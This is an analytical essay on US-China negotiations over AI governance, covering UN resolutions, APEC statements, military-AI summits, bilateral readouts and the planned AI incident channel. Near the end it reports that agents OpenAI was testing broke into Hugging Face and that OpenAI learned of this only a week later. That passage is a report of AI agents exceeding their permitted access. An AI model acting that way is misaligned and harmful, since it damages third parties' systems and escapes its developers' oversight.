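A government that co-sponsors a resolution puts its name on the text, which goes further than letting it pass without objection. Both governments had reasons to co-sponsor. A spokesman for the American mission to the UN said that diplomats had negotiated the Chinese text to further the approach of the American one. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary. They do overlap a good deal, since Chinese diplomats reused the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and American diplomats had already promised help for poorer countries in March.

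Each government also accepted a clause that the other could quote against it. China accepted a call to stop using AI that breaches human rights law, although it uses AI to censor and to watch its critics. The United States keeps chips from Chinese companies but accepted a call for a non-discriminatory business environment. Neither changed course afterwards. Washington tightened its chip rules again five months after the July vote, and Beijing still hasn't ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

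General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are not binding, and the wording lets each government claim to follow them. Washington can argue that a security control is not discrimination, and Beijing can argue that its systems comply with the human rights law it has accepted.

The two resolutions are an imperfect comparison. Chinese diplomats went second and could build on wording that everyone had just approved. Joe Biden was president both times, so the resolutions are not evidence of what his successor would accept. Both texts also cover only non-military AI, which let the negotiators avoid their hardest subject.

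### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on technology in which governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The United States and China both accepted the compact.

Six months later, under President Trump, an American diplomat told the Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. American diplomats had made this UN programme the purpose of their own AI resolution a year earlier, in March 2024, but Washington would no longer accept that language.

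Even so, on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, setting the rules for the panel and the dialogue. The panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They write an annual report on the research, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They cannot regulate companies, inspect laboratories or settle disputes.

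The split became formal on 13 February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The nominees included two Americans and two Chinese.

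Washington's strongest argument is that advisory bodies can lead to treaties. The UN's climate panel also had no power to regulate when governments set it up in 1988, but its first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations that produced the 1992 climate treaty. A government that doesn't want an AI treaty therefore has some reason to object before the AI panel's first report comes out. But governments chose to negotiate the climate treaty, and the United States was free to refuse it. The American vote also came too late to stop the AI panel, which already existed under a resolution that Washington had let through.

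China gave up little by voting for the panel. The panel gives substance to China's claim that the UN is the "main channel" for AI governance, and the panel's report can't require China to open its laboratories because it makes no prescriptions. Panel members could still embarrass China by writing candidly about surveillance.

The dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments can take part without agreeing to any text, and their objections don't have to be resolved through negotiation. Both governments had made their views known well before the meeting. China promised its support in 2025, and Kratsios criticised the dialogue in New Delhi.

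### APEC in 2025: an initiative that names AI

APEC calls its 21 members "economies" because they include Hong Kong and Taiwan as well as states. Its decisions are not binding, but they require consensus, and it is the one regional body where American and Chinese leaders have had to agree on AI wording two years in a row.

APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. In it, APEC (2025) calls for "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all" and sets three goals: helping members to adopt AI, building skills, and attracting investment in data centres and power supply. The measures are mild. Members may review their own readiness for AI, exchange policy advice and encourage companies to invest. APEC committees will review progress each year, with a final review in 2030. The leaders also acknowledge their "different approaches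 to their respective AI policies".

Beijing could recognise its priorities in the goal on skills and the passage about enabling all members to contribute to AI and benefit from it, and Washington could recognise its priorities in the emphasis on adoption and private investment. The text does not mention the United Nations or use the words that had caused disputes elsewhere, including "safety", "human rights", "regulation" and "governance".

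The leaders left Xi's World AI Cooperation Organization out of the initiative, although he promoted it in his speech at the same meeting, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. They acknowledged South Korea's plan for an Asia-Pacific AI Center, specifying that South Korea would fund and run it alone, and also acknowledged "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies". China could count its organization among those efforts without the United States having to endorse it.

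### APEC in 2026: what became of China's AI statement

China chaired APEC in 2026 and planned to go further. On 23 July ministers met in Chengdu for APEC's Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting. All parties agreed to promote "digital and AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026), so the word "AI" was still acceptable to them that summer.

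On 16 November senior officials met in Shenzhen to prepare the leaders' meeting. The Egyptian news site El Balad (2026) reported that China put forward a statement on the digital economy, AI and human well-being. The draft called for wider use of AI to improve people's lives and for action against unsafe AI development and widening digital divides. The same day, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips.

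Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the officials' meeting, told reporters the next day that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI and had discussed its "safe deployment and responsible application", according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Asked about chips and competition between the United States and China, he said that AI should not belong exclusively to particular groups or countries, but acknowledged that members might take different paths to cooperation, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美科技競爭 陸APEC高官會主席*.

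On 19 November the leaders adopted two relevant texts, their main declaration, called the Shenzhen Outlook, and a separate statement on "Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity" (Xinhua, *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity*, 2026). Chinese officials had arrived with proposals on digital trade, connectivity and AI, and the meeting ended with three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026). The separate statement is therefore very probably China's AI proposal under a new name. If it is, China kept its statement, but "artificial intelligence" in the title became "digital and emerging technologies" and "human well-being" became "employment and prosperity".

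Whether the Outlook itself names AI depends on the language. In the English passages on innovation, APEC (2026) writes of "digital and emerging technologies" again and again, and "AI" occurs only in the title of the Gyeongju initiative. The Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), contains the Chinese term for artificial intelligence (人工智能) three times. Two of these are also names, of the initiative and of the ministers' meeting. The third is in a sentence about risks:

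| English version | Chinese version | Literal translation of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies" | 蓄意滥用人工智能和其他新兴技术 | deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies |
| "human-centric innovation" | 以人民为中心的创新 | innovation centred on the people |

APEC negotiates in English, so the governments agreed to the English sentence, which does not mention AI. The Chinese translation renders "digital and emerging technologies" word for word elsewhere, so its mention of AI here stands out. An earlier English draft may have named AI, and the Chinese version may have kept it. But the translation is loose in other places too. In English, the leaders call for transparency about measures that may disrupt supply chains, which could include export controls. The Chinese version suggests that a lack of transparency causes the disruption.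 The translators may have named AI to explain a vague phrase to their readers. TASS, the Russian state news agency, did this when it reported that APEC would fight the criminal use of artificial intelligence, then quoted the English sentence, which does not mention AI.

"Centred on the people" is a slogan of the Communist Party under Xi. It uses *renmin* (人民), the people as a political body, whereas the phrase 以人为本 in China's 2023 Initiative uses *ren* (人), human beings. The English does not show this important difference.

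### Did "super intelligence" cause the change?

Trump had proposed the name "super intelligence" in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" suggests something that isn't real, according to the Hungarian site Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), which drew on the South Korean agency Yonhap. APEC's change in wording fits that timing. Its leaders had written of "digital technologies, including AI" in their 2025 declaration, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, and ministers used "AI" in July. The leaders avoided the term only after September.

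Shortly before the adoption, Taiwan's delegation said the main disputes were about concepts, names and vocabulary, including "AI" and "SI", according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). China had hoped for agreement by the evening of the 17th but did not get it. The delegation added that the disagreement was not simply between the United States and China, and that APEC often negotiates until the last moment.

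This is good evidence that the name was in dispute, because it comes from people who were in the building and Taiwan had no obvious motive to invent a quarrel over terminology. It doesn't establish who asked for "digital and emerging technologies", or whether the phrase was a compromise over the name alone. A government could also have preferred the phrase because it said less about the technology, whatever it was called. Trump's speech at the meeting suggests both motives, since he used "SI" and opposed any "globalist" regulation of it.

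The Outlook supports "responsible approaches" to technology but does not mention the safe deployment of AI that Chen had described two days earlier. It encourages members to close digital divides between social groups and between town and country, but not between rich and poor countries, which is the centre of China's case. American negotiators could be satisfied with "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" and with a clause on respecting intellectual property in developing new technologies, which would be useful in a dispute over distillation. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) noted that observers had expected China to push for AI regulation, but that the leaders merely praised APEC's efforts to advance discussions.

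As host in Shenzhen, China had reason to settle for a thin text, which was much better for Xi than none. In 2018, the APEC leaders' meeting in Papua New Guinea ended without a joint communiqué because of a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. China also chose to call the text an "Outlook" instead of the customary "Declaration", according to a Reuters report cited by 聯合新聞網.

Chinese accounts of the summit went further than the Shenzhen Outlook. Global Times still called it a "Leaders' Declaration". *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026), The Standard's report on Foreign Minister Wang Yi's closing briefing, lists AI governance among the summit's priorities, but the Outlook doesn't mention it in either language.

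Business leaders did accept the word. Their own summit in Shenzhen produced an initiative on 18 November that promoted AI for small companies, "controllable and reliable" technology, and the UN's sustainable development goals, TASS reported. TASS attributed the text to APEC's member economies, but the companies' endorsement does not commit any government.

### Military AI

China stopped signing joint texts on military AI before the United States did. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first summit's Call to Action. They recognised that an army could suffer by adopting AI too slowly or too early and invited states to write national strategies and principles, but they accepted no limit on any weapon.

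On the last day of the summit the United States published its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The revised version of November 2023 lists ten non-binding measures for armed forces, such as legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Thirty-one countries had joined by that month and 58 a year later, but China and Russia had not.

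The February version also called on states to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials dropped that request from the November version.

China had a respectable argument for refusing. Washington wrote the declaration and then invited others to endorse it, so a Chinese signature would have made an American text look like a common standard. Beijing had also set out a different idea of responsible conduct in a 2021 paper for the UN talks on conventional weapons, in which it asked major countries to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". The American measures govern how a military uses AI but do not limit the advantage it may seek. Still, the measures are sensible and would make Chinese systems safer too, and Beijing could have adopted them without endorsing the declaration.

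South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. Some 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its Blueprint for Action. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. The Blueprint restored the sentence on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which may have been one obstacle because it covers early warning and command systems that Beijing keeps secret. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed to a narrower promise that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Blueprint was also longer and more specific than the Call to Action in other respects, so the nuclear sentence can't explain the refusal by itself.

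By the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States had stopped signing too. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, *Pathways to Action*, which contains 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Several of these were close to what Washington had asked of other governments in 2023. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate.

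The American position on autonomous weapons moved the same way. In December 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution to continue talks on them. In November 2025 it voted against a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. China abstained both times, which fits its habit of calling for a ban in general terms while defining the banned weapons narrowly.

### The decisions, text by text

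| Text | Disputed or telling words | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, Feb 2023 | National strategies for "responsible" military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration on military AI, Feb and Nov 2023 | Ten American-drafted measures; nuclear sentence dropped in November | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265, Mar 2024 | Stop using AI that can't comply with human rights law | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
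| General Assembly resolution 78/311, July 2024 | "Non-discriminatory" business environment | Co-sponsored | Sponsored |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Sept 2024 | Human control over "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution 79/325, Aug 2025 | A UN panel and dialogue on AI | Let it pass without a vote | Let it pass without a vote |
| APEC AI Initiative, Nov 2025 | "Different approaches" to AI policy | Accepted | Accepted |
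| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, Feb 2026 | Human responsibility for weapons that use AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Vote on the UN panel's 40 members, Feb 2026 | None; a list of names | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook, Nov 2026 | "Digital and emerging technologies" in place of "AI" | Accepted | Accepted, as host |

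## Bilateral talks and the separate accounts each government publishes

All 21 APEC members had to accept every sentence of the Shenzhen Outlook. But when American and Chinese officials meet alone to discuss AI, each government publishes its own readout, and readers have to compare the two to work out what the governments agreed on.

If nearly the same sentence appears in both governments' readouts, officials almost certainly agreed on the wording beforehand, since two press offices are unlikely to choose it independently. A claim that appears in only one readout is much less reliable. In 2025, several informal deals between Washington and Beijing fell apart because the two sides disagreed about the terms, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

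### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi decided to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the US delegation, and the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led China's.

Both governments said that AI brings opportunities and risks and that the exchange had been constructive. The White House also called it "candid", which in diplomacy usually means open disagreement. China's foreign ministry called it "in-depth" and "professional".

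Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House reported that American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". China's foreign ministry reported that its officials took a stern position on American restrictions and suppression in AI, and promoted the UN as the main channel for governing it. The Americans had come to talk about risks, while the Chinese also wanted to talk about chip controls, which American officials had told reporters were not up for negotiation. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

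### Lima, November 2024

Six months later the accounts matched much more closely. After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that they wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner.

One of the two sentences seems to have come from Washington and the other from Beijing. The United States, Britain and France had already promised that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American arms control official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The phrase "prudent and responsible" is close to the wording on military AI in China's 2023 Initiative. Each government therefore got a sentence it already liked, which the other could accept without giving up much.

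The readouts otherwise differed. China's foreign ministry listed four "red lines" that the United States must not cross, including China's right to development. It also reported Xi's criticism of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. The White House reported that Biden had raised Chinese cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

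The nuclear sentence is the best evidence of agreement in the bilateral record on AI because both governments published it. But neither set up a way to check or build on it, and Biden left office two months later. When Trump and Xi met Russian President Vladimir Putin in November 2026, the three leaders agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by WGCU.

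### Beijing, May 2026

Xi brought AI back into the talks under Trump. In Busan on 30 October 2025, he proposed that the two countries cooperate on AI, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The Diplomat reported that the White House's response was unclear.

At the Beijing summit the following May, the main official accounts left AI out. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout of the 14 May talks, doesn't mention it, and neither does *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), the ministry's readout from the next day. The White House fact sheet of 17 May also omits AI, although it mentions beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft.

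US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Beijing, and the public learned of the talks from interviews and a press briefing. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing "guardrails" and would draw up a protocol of best practices, meant to stop "non-state bad actors" misusing the most advanced AI, Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Five days later foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on improving AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

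Both sides confirmed that there would be talks, but they described them differently. Bessent wanted to keep criminals and terrorists away from dangerous models, while Guo spoke of governance, the much broader term China usually uses. Bessent thought Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, whereas Guo presented the talks as a mutual exchange between two governments, which doesn't imply that either is ahead.

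Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, gave a less confident assessment, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Four months later, the two governments announced something more definite.

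### "A constructive relationship of strategic stability"

The phrase that both governments published in May covers their whole relationship. China used it publicly first, in a Foreign Ministry readout of 14 May that quoted Xi as saying he and Trump had agreed on a "new vision" of building "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Three days later the White House wrote that the two countries should build such a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity".

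Xi presented the phrase as already agreed, so American officials may have helped write it. Its central term, "strategic stability," is also familiar in Washington from arms control, where it means that neither nuclear power is tempted to strike first in a crisis because neither would gain by it. The United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement on strategic stability in 1990.

Xi defined the phrase far more broadly. He wanted cooperation to be the mainstay, competition to stay within "proper limits", differences to be manageable and both sides to be able to expect peace. "Proper limits" matters most for AI because it lets Beijing call a new export control a breach of the presidents' understanding, as its commerce ministry did after the chip rule of November 2026.

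The American qualifiers, fairness and reciprocity, can in turn give Washington grounds to object when China restricts rare earths or closes its market to American companies. By September both governments had added "respect", and their accounts of the Washington summit each refer to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Beijing favours the word, and Xi had asked for peaceful coexistence "on the basis of mutual respect" during his private meeting with Trump in May. The White House accepted it in the text of its September fact sheet but kept "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship" in the title.

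### Washington, September 2026, line by line

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held preparatory talks in New York on Sunday 20 September. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), their teams had candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges during consultations on trade. The next day Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", according to the news report *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state actors who carry out cyberattacks.

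Security officials and diplomats ran the Geneva talks, but these later talks came from the two men who negotiate tariffs. They have the presidents' trust and meet often. The risk is that either side could hold up the AI talks to get its way on trade.

Xi's state visit followed on 23–25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House sentences come from its fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese ones come from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

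| Subject | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "The two countries established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "The two sides agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its task | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
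| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The technology's name | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | Not in the list |

Apart from the forum's name, the two governments describe the forum, its task and the channel in such similar sentences that officials must have agreed on an English text. That agreement makes these the firmest joint commitments on AI of Trump's second term, even though nobody signed them. The two sides promised only to exchange views and set up a way to reach each other.

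Two small differences remain, though neither looks like a dispute. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese ministry wrote that they had agreed to establish it, as if some work remained. The White House's "by November" also allows an earlier meeting than the ministry's "in November". *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, translated the American wording as "before November".

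The summaries of what the presidents told each other differ more in tone. In the Chinese account that Sputnik carried, Xi said that the two AI powers should play to their own strengths and not put up defences against each other. He also called for joint action against the abuse of AI and for continued human control over it. According to the same account, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity, and that the two countries should continue their dialogue and strengthen cooperation.

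Two days later, Trump sounded much less cooperative. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" because it was well ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two statements are compatible, since a president can want to talk about risks and still refuse to share technology. But someone who read only the Chinese account would not have learned about the refusal.

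### The name "super intelligence"

Within a day, China's official accounts undercut the claim that Xi had accepted Trump's name for the technology. The White House published its fact sheet late in the evening of 25 September, Washington time. About six hours later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the official news agency's first report of the agreement, used "artificial intelligence" throughout, as did the foreign ministry's list. Chinese officials had probably read the American version by then, so their choice of words looks deliberate.

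Reporters then asked the foreign ministry about the difference. A spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the two sides could communicate more "to seek consensus", which implies that the presidents had not already reached one. This was a polite denial that neither objected to Trump's term nor accused the White House of inventing anything.

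Trump's complaint that "artificial" sounds fake makes sense in everyday English, where artificial flowers and smiles are imitations, but the scientists who chose the term in the 1950s meant that people had made the intelligence. The Chinese term 人工智能 also has that meaning, since *rengong* (人工) means "man-made", the opposite of "natural".

The new name poses a practical problem because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. If officials also use it for a chatbot that books restaurants, they will need another word for the system that worries researchers. An "SI incident" could then mean any serious AI accident or only one involving the most powerful systems, and the two governments would need to know which before agreeing on a threshold for raising the alarm.

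China gave up almost nothing by respecting the American president's choice of word, but it had its own reasons not to adopt it. It had spent three years building an initiative, a world organisation and several action plans with "artificial intelligence" in their titles. Adopting the American word would also have suggested that Washington has the right to name the technology for everyone.

Trump repeated his claim on 20 November, telling reporters that Xi liked the term too. Xi may well have said so in private, but in the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting a day earlier he talks about "AI", and news readers still see different names for the same forum. Berkowitz (2026) put the American name in quotation marks in the headline of an Axios article, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

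### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

China published a readout of the Shenzhen talks the same day, but the United States had not published one by 20 November. The American account comes from interviews and a press conference after Trump and his officials had flown home.

According to the Chinese readout, the talks were "positive and constructive", and the leaders promised an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability and greater cooperation on AI. Global Times, citing Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against the "safety risks" of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which also draws on Xinhua, uses "security risks" instead. Both phrases probably translate *anquan*.

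Bessent gave the American account on CNBC on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let the technology be "autonomous for major military actions", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

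The American and Chinese accounts differ in three important ways:

- Bessent described an agreement between two presidents. The sentence on human control in the Chinese account is something Xi said to Trump, with no recorded answer.
- Bessent spoke about military decisions. Xi's sentence covers all AI, so it includes weapons by implication, but Xinhua's account does not mention them.
- Bessent asked for human involvement, and Xi for human control, which sounds more demanding.

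Bessent may still be right. He was also the first to announce the AI talks, during the Beijing summit in May, and the Chinese spokesman confirmed them within a week. His sentence also doesn't contradict anything Xi said. But until China confirms the military understanding, Bessent's account is the only source for it, while the nuclear sentence of 2024 appears in both governments' readouts.

Bessent's wording also became weaker as the interview went on. He first spoke of "any military decisions", a rule that, read literally, would forbid a warship's automatic defensive guns. He then narrowed this to "major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Armies already meet that last standard, since a general orders the operation even if machines then pick every target.

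There is still a reasonable case for such a promise. It covers conventional war, which the Lima sentence did not, and each government would benefit from knowing that the other will not let software start a battle. But as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They also have not defined what counts as a "major" action.

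American military policy is meanwhile moving towards more autonomy. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and skills as AI spreads through the armed forces, but Congress had not passed them.

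At the White House on 20 November, Trump said the technology "may be too super", so he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. WGCU noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The White House did not answer Frudd's request for more detail before he published.

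A day earlier Trump had promised APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" regulation. The two positions are consistent if he objects to rules written by many governments but is willing to consider a deal with the one country he regards as a rival in AI. That reading also explains "the two of us". A two-country deal would be awkward for Xi, who tells developing countries that a few powers should not write the rules for everyone. This may be one reason the Chinese accounts refer to "communication and coordination" and do not mention joint guardrails.

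### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the three summits of 2026. In Bessent's description, each side should be able to send the other a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. The governments have not settled, or at least not published, the details that would make it work:

- **When it opens.** The White House announced the channel without a starting date, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site.
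- **What counts as an incident, and what a warning must contain.** InfoCom found both unclear in September. Bessent's dangers in New York ranged from runaway agents to criminals with powerful models, and these would call for different warnings.
- **Who answers, and what happens next.** Public statements identified neither the staff nor the steps that follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the presidents met.
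- **Whether military systems are included.** The two armed forces are to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so an accident with a military AI system might belong to either channel.

An American accident from July 2026 shows why these details matter. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing promptly, because even OpenAI did not know for a week. The most useful call might have come from the Chinese side, asking whether the attack was deliberate, and Bessent's description does not cover such a call.

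Washington also depends on its companies for information. California's law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. In China, rules in force since November 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The Chinese government is therefore likely to learn sooner about an accident on its own territory, though it is less in the habit of telling others.

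Open models raise another difficulty. If a gang in a third country uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, it is hard to say whether that counts as an incident involving one of China's models, which would oblige Beijing to call. The Chinese developer may never learn of the attack. Bessent has already made the question harder to discuss calmly. In the interview of 20 November he said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He knew this was not true of the Hugging Face attack, which he had blamed on OpenAI's management in September.

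A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Chinese officials often prefer to settle on a position before they talk, and may see an early call as an attempt to extract a concession. An alert about a runaway AI agent would be useful only in the first hours, when neither side has a position yet.

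The November round of the dialogue was the obvious chance to settle these points, but neither president's account of Shenzhen mentions a separate session. Bessent had said in September that officials would meet there, though The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will also have to deal with the promised tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January, according to AsiaOne and The Straits Times.

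## Which wording both governments could sign

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although they couldn't agree on a name for the technology. Agreements like this are common among people who don't share values, and a lawyer, a philosopher and a group of psychologists have explained them differently. Each explanation leads to different advice about what to put in a joint text on AI.

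### Agreeing without sharing values

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. One voter may want to protect a rare bird because nature has value in itself, and another because the species might yield a medicine, but both can support the same law. When people disagree about an abstraction, Sunstein says, they move to something more particular. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he adds that people can also agree on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech while disagreeing about much else, which helps them write constitutions.

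This predicts that governments can agree on AI texts that name a specific practice, such as a telephone line, and leave out the reasons for it. They should also be able to agree on a formula so general that each can read its own values into it, such as "human-centric" AI. Wording between these two levels is difficult to agree on. "Unilateral coercive measures", for example, is a matter of principle but specific enough to read as an accusation.

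The incident channel and the New Delhi declaration fit this prediction, but military AI fits it less well. In November 2024 China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier it had declined to endorse a text whose more detailed sentence also covered the information that leaders rely on. More specific wording helps when governments disagree only about reasons, but not when the specific practice would require one of them to give something up.

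Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They proposed that researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about its long-term effects work together on selected projects that benefit both groups, while continuing to disagree. The idea is harder to apply to rival states. A researcher loses little if the other group does less than its share, but a government that warns a rival about an accident gives away information and may get nothing back.

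The American philosopher John Rawls set a higher standard in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions or philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each party keeps only while it is useful. His examples of a modus vivendi include a treaty between two states with conflicting aims and religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true faith, so either side would have dropped toleration once it was strong enough.

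On Rawls's account, therefore, an AI text will last only if both governments have moral reasons to support it that don't depend on who is ahead. Most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI looks like a modus vivendi. In Shenzhen, Trump, whose party had just lost both chambers of Congress, told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

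Human control over nuclear weapons is the most likely exception. The Chinese Communist Party has insisted since Mao Zedong's time that "the Party commands the gun," which rules out giving that command to software. Americans expect an elected civilian to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and to answer for the decision. The two principles are very different, but neither depends on the military balance. Rawls was writing mainly about citizens of a single democracy, so applying his idea to two governments stretches it a good deal.

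### Sacred values and symbolic concessions

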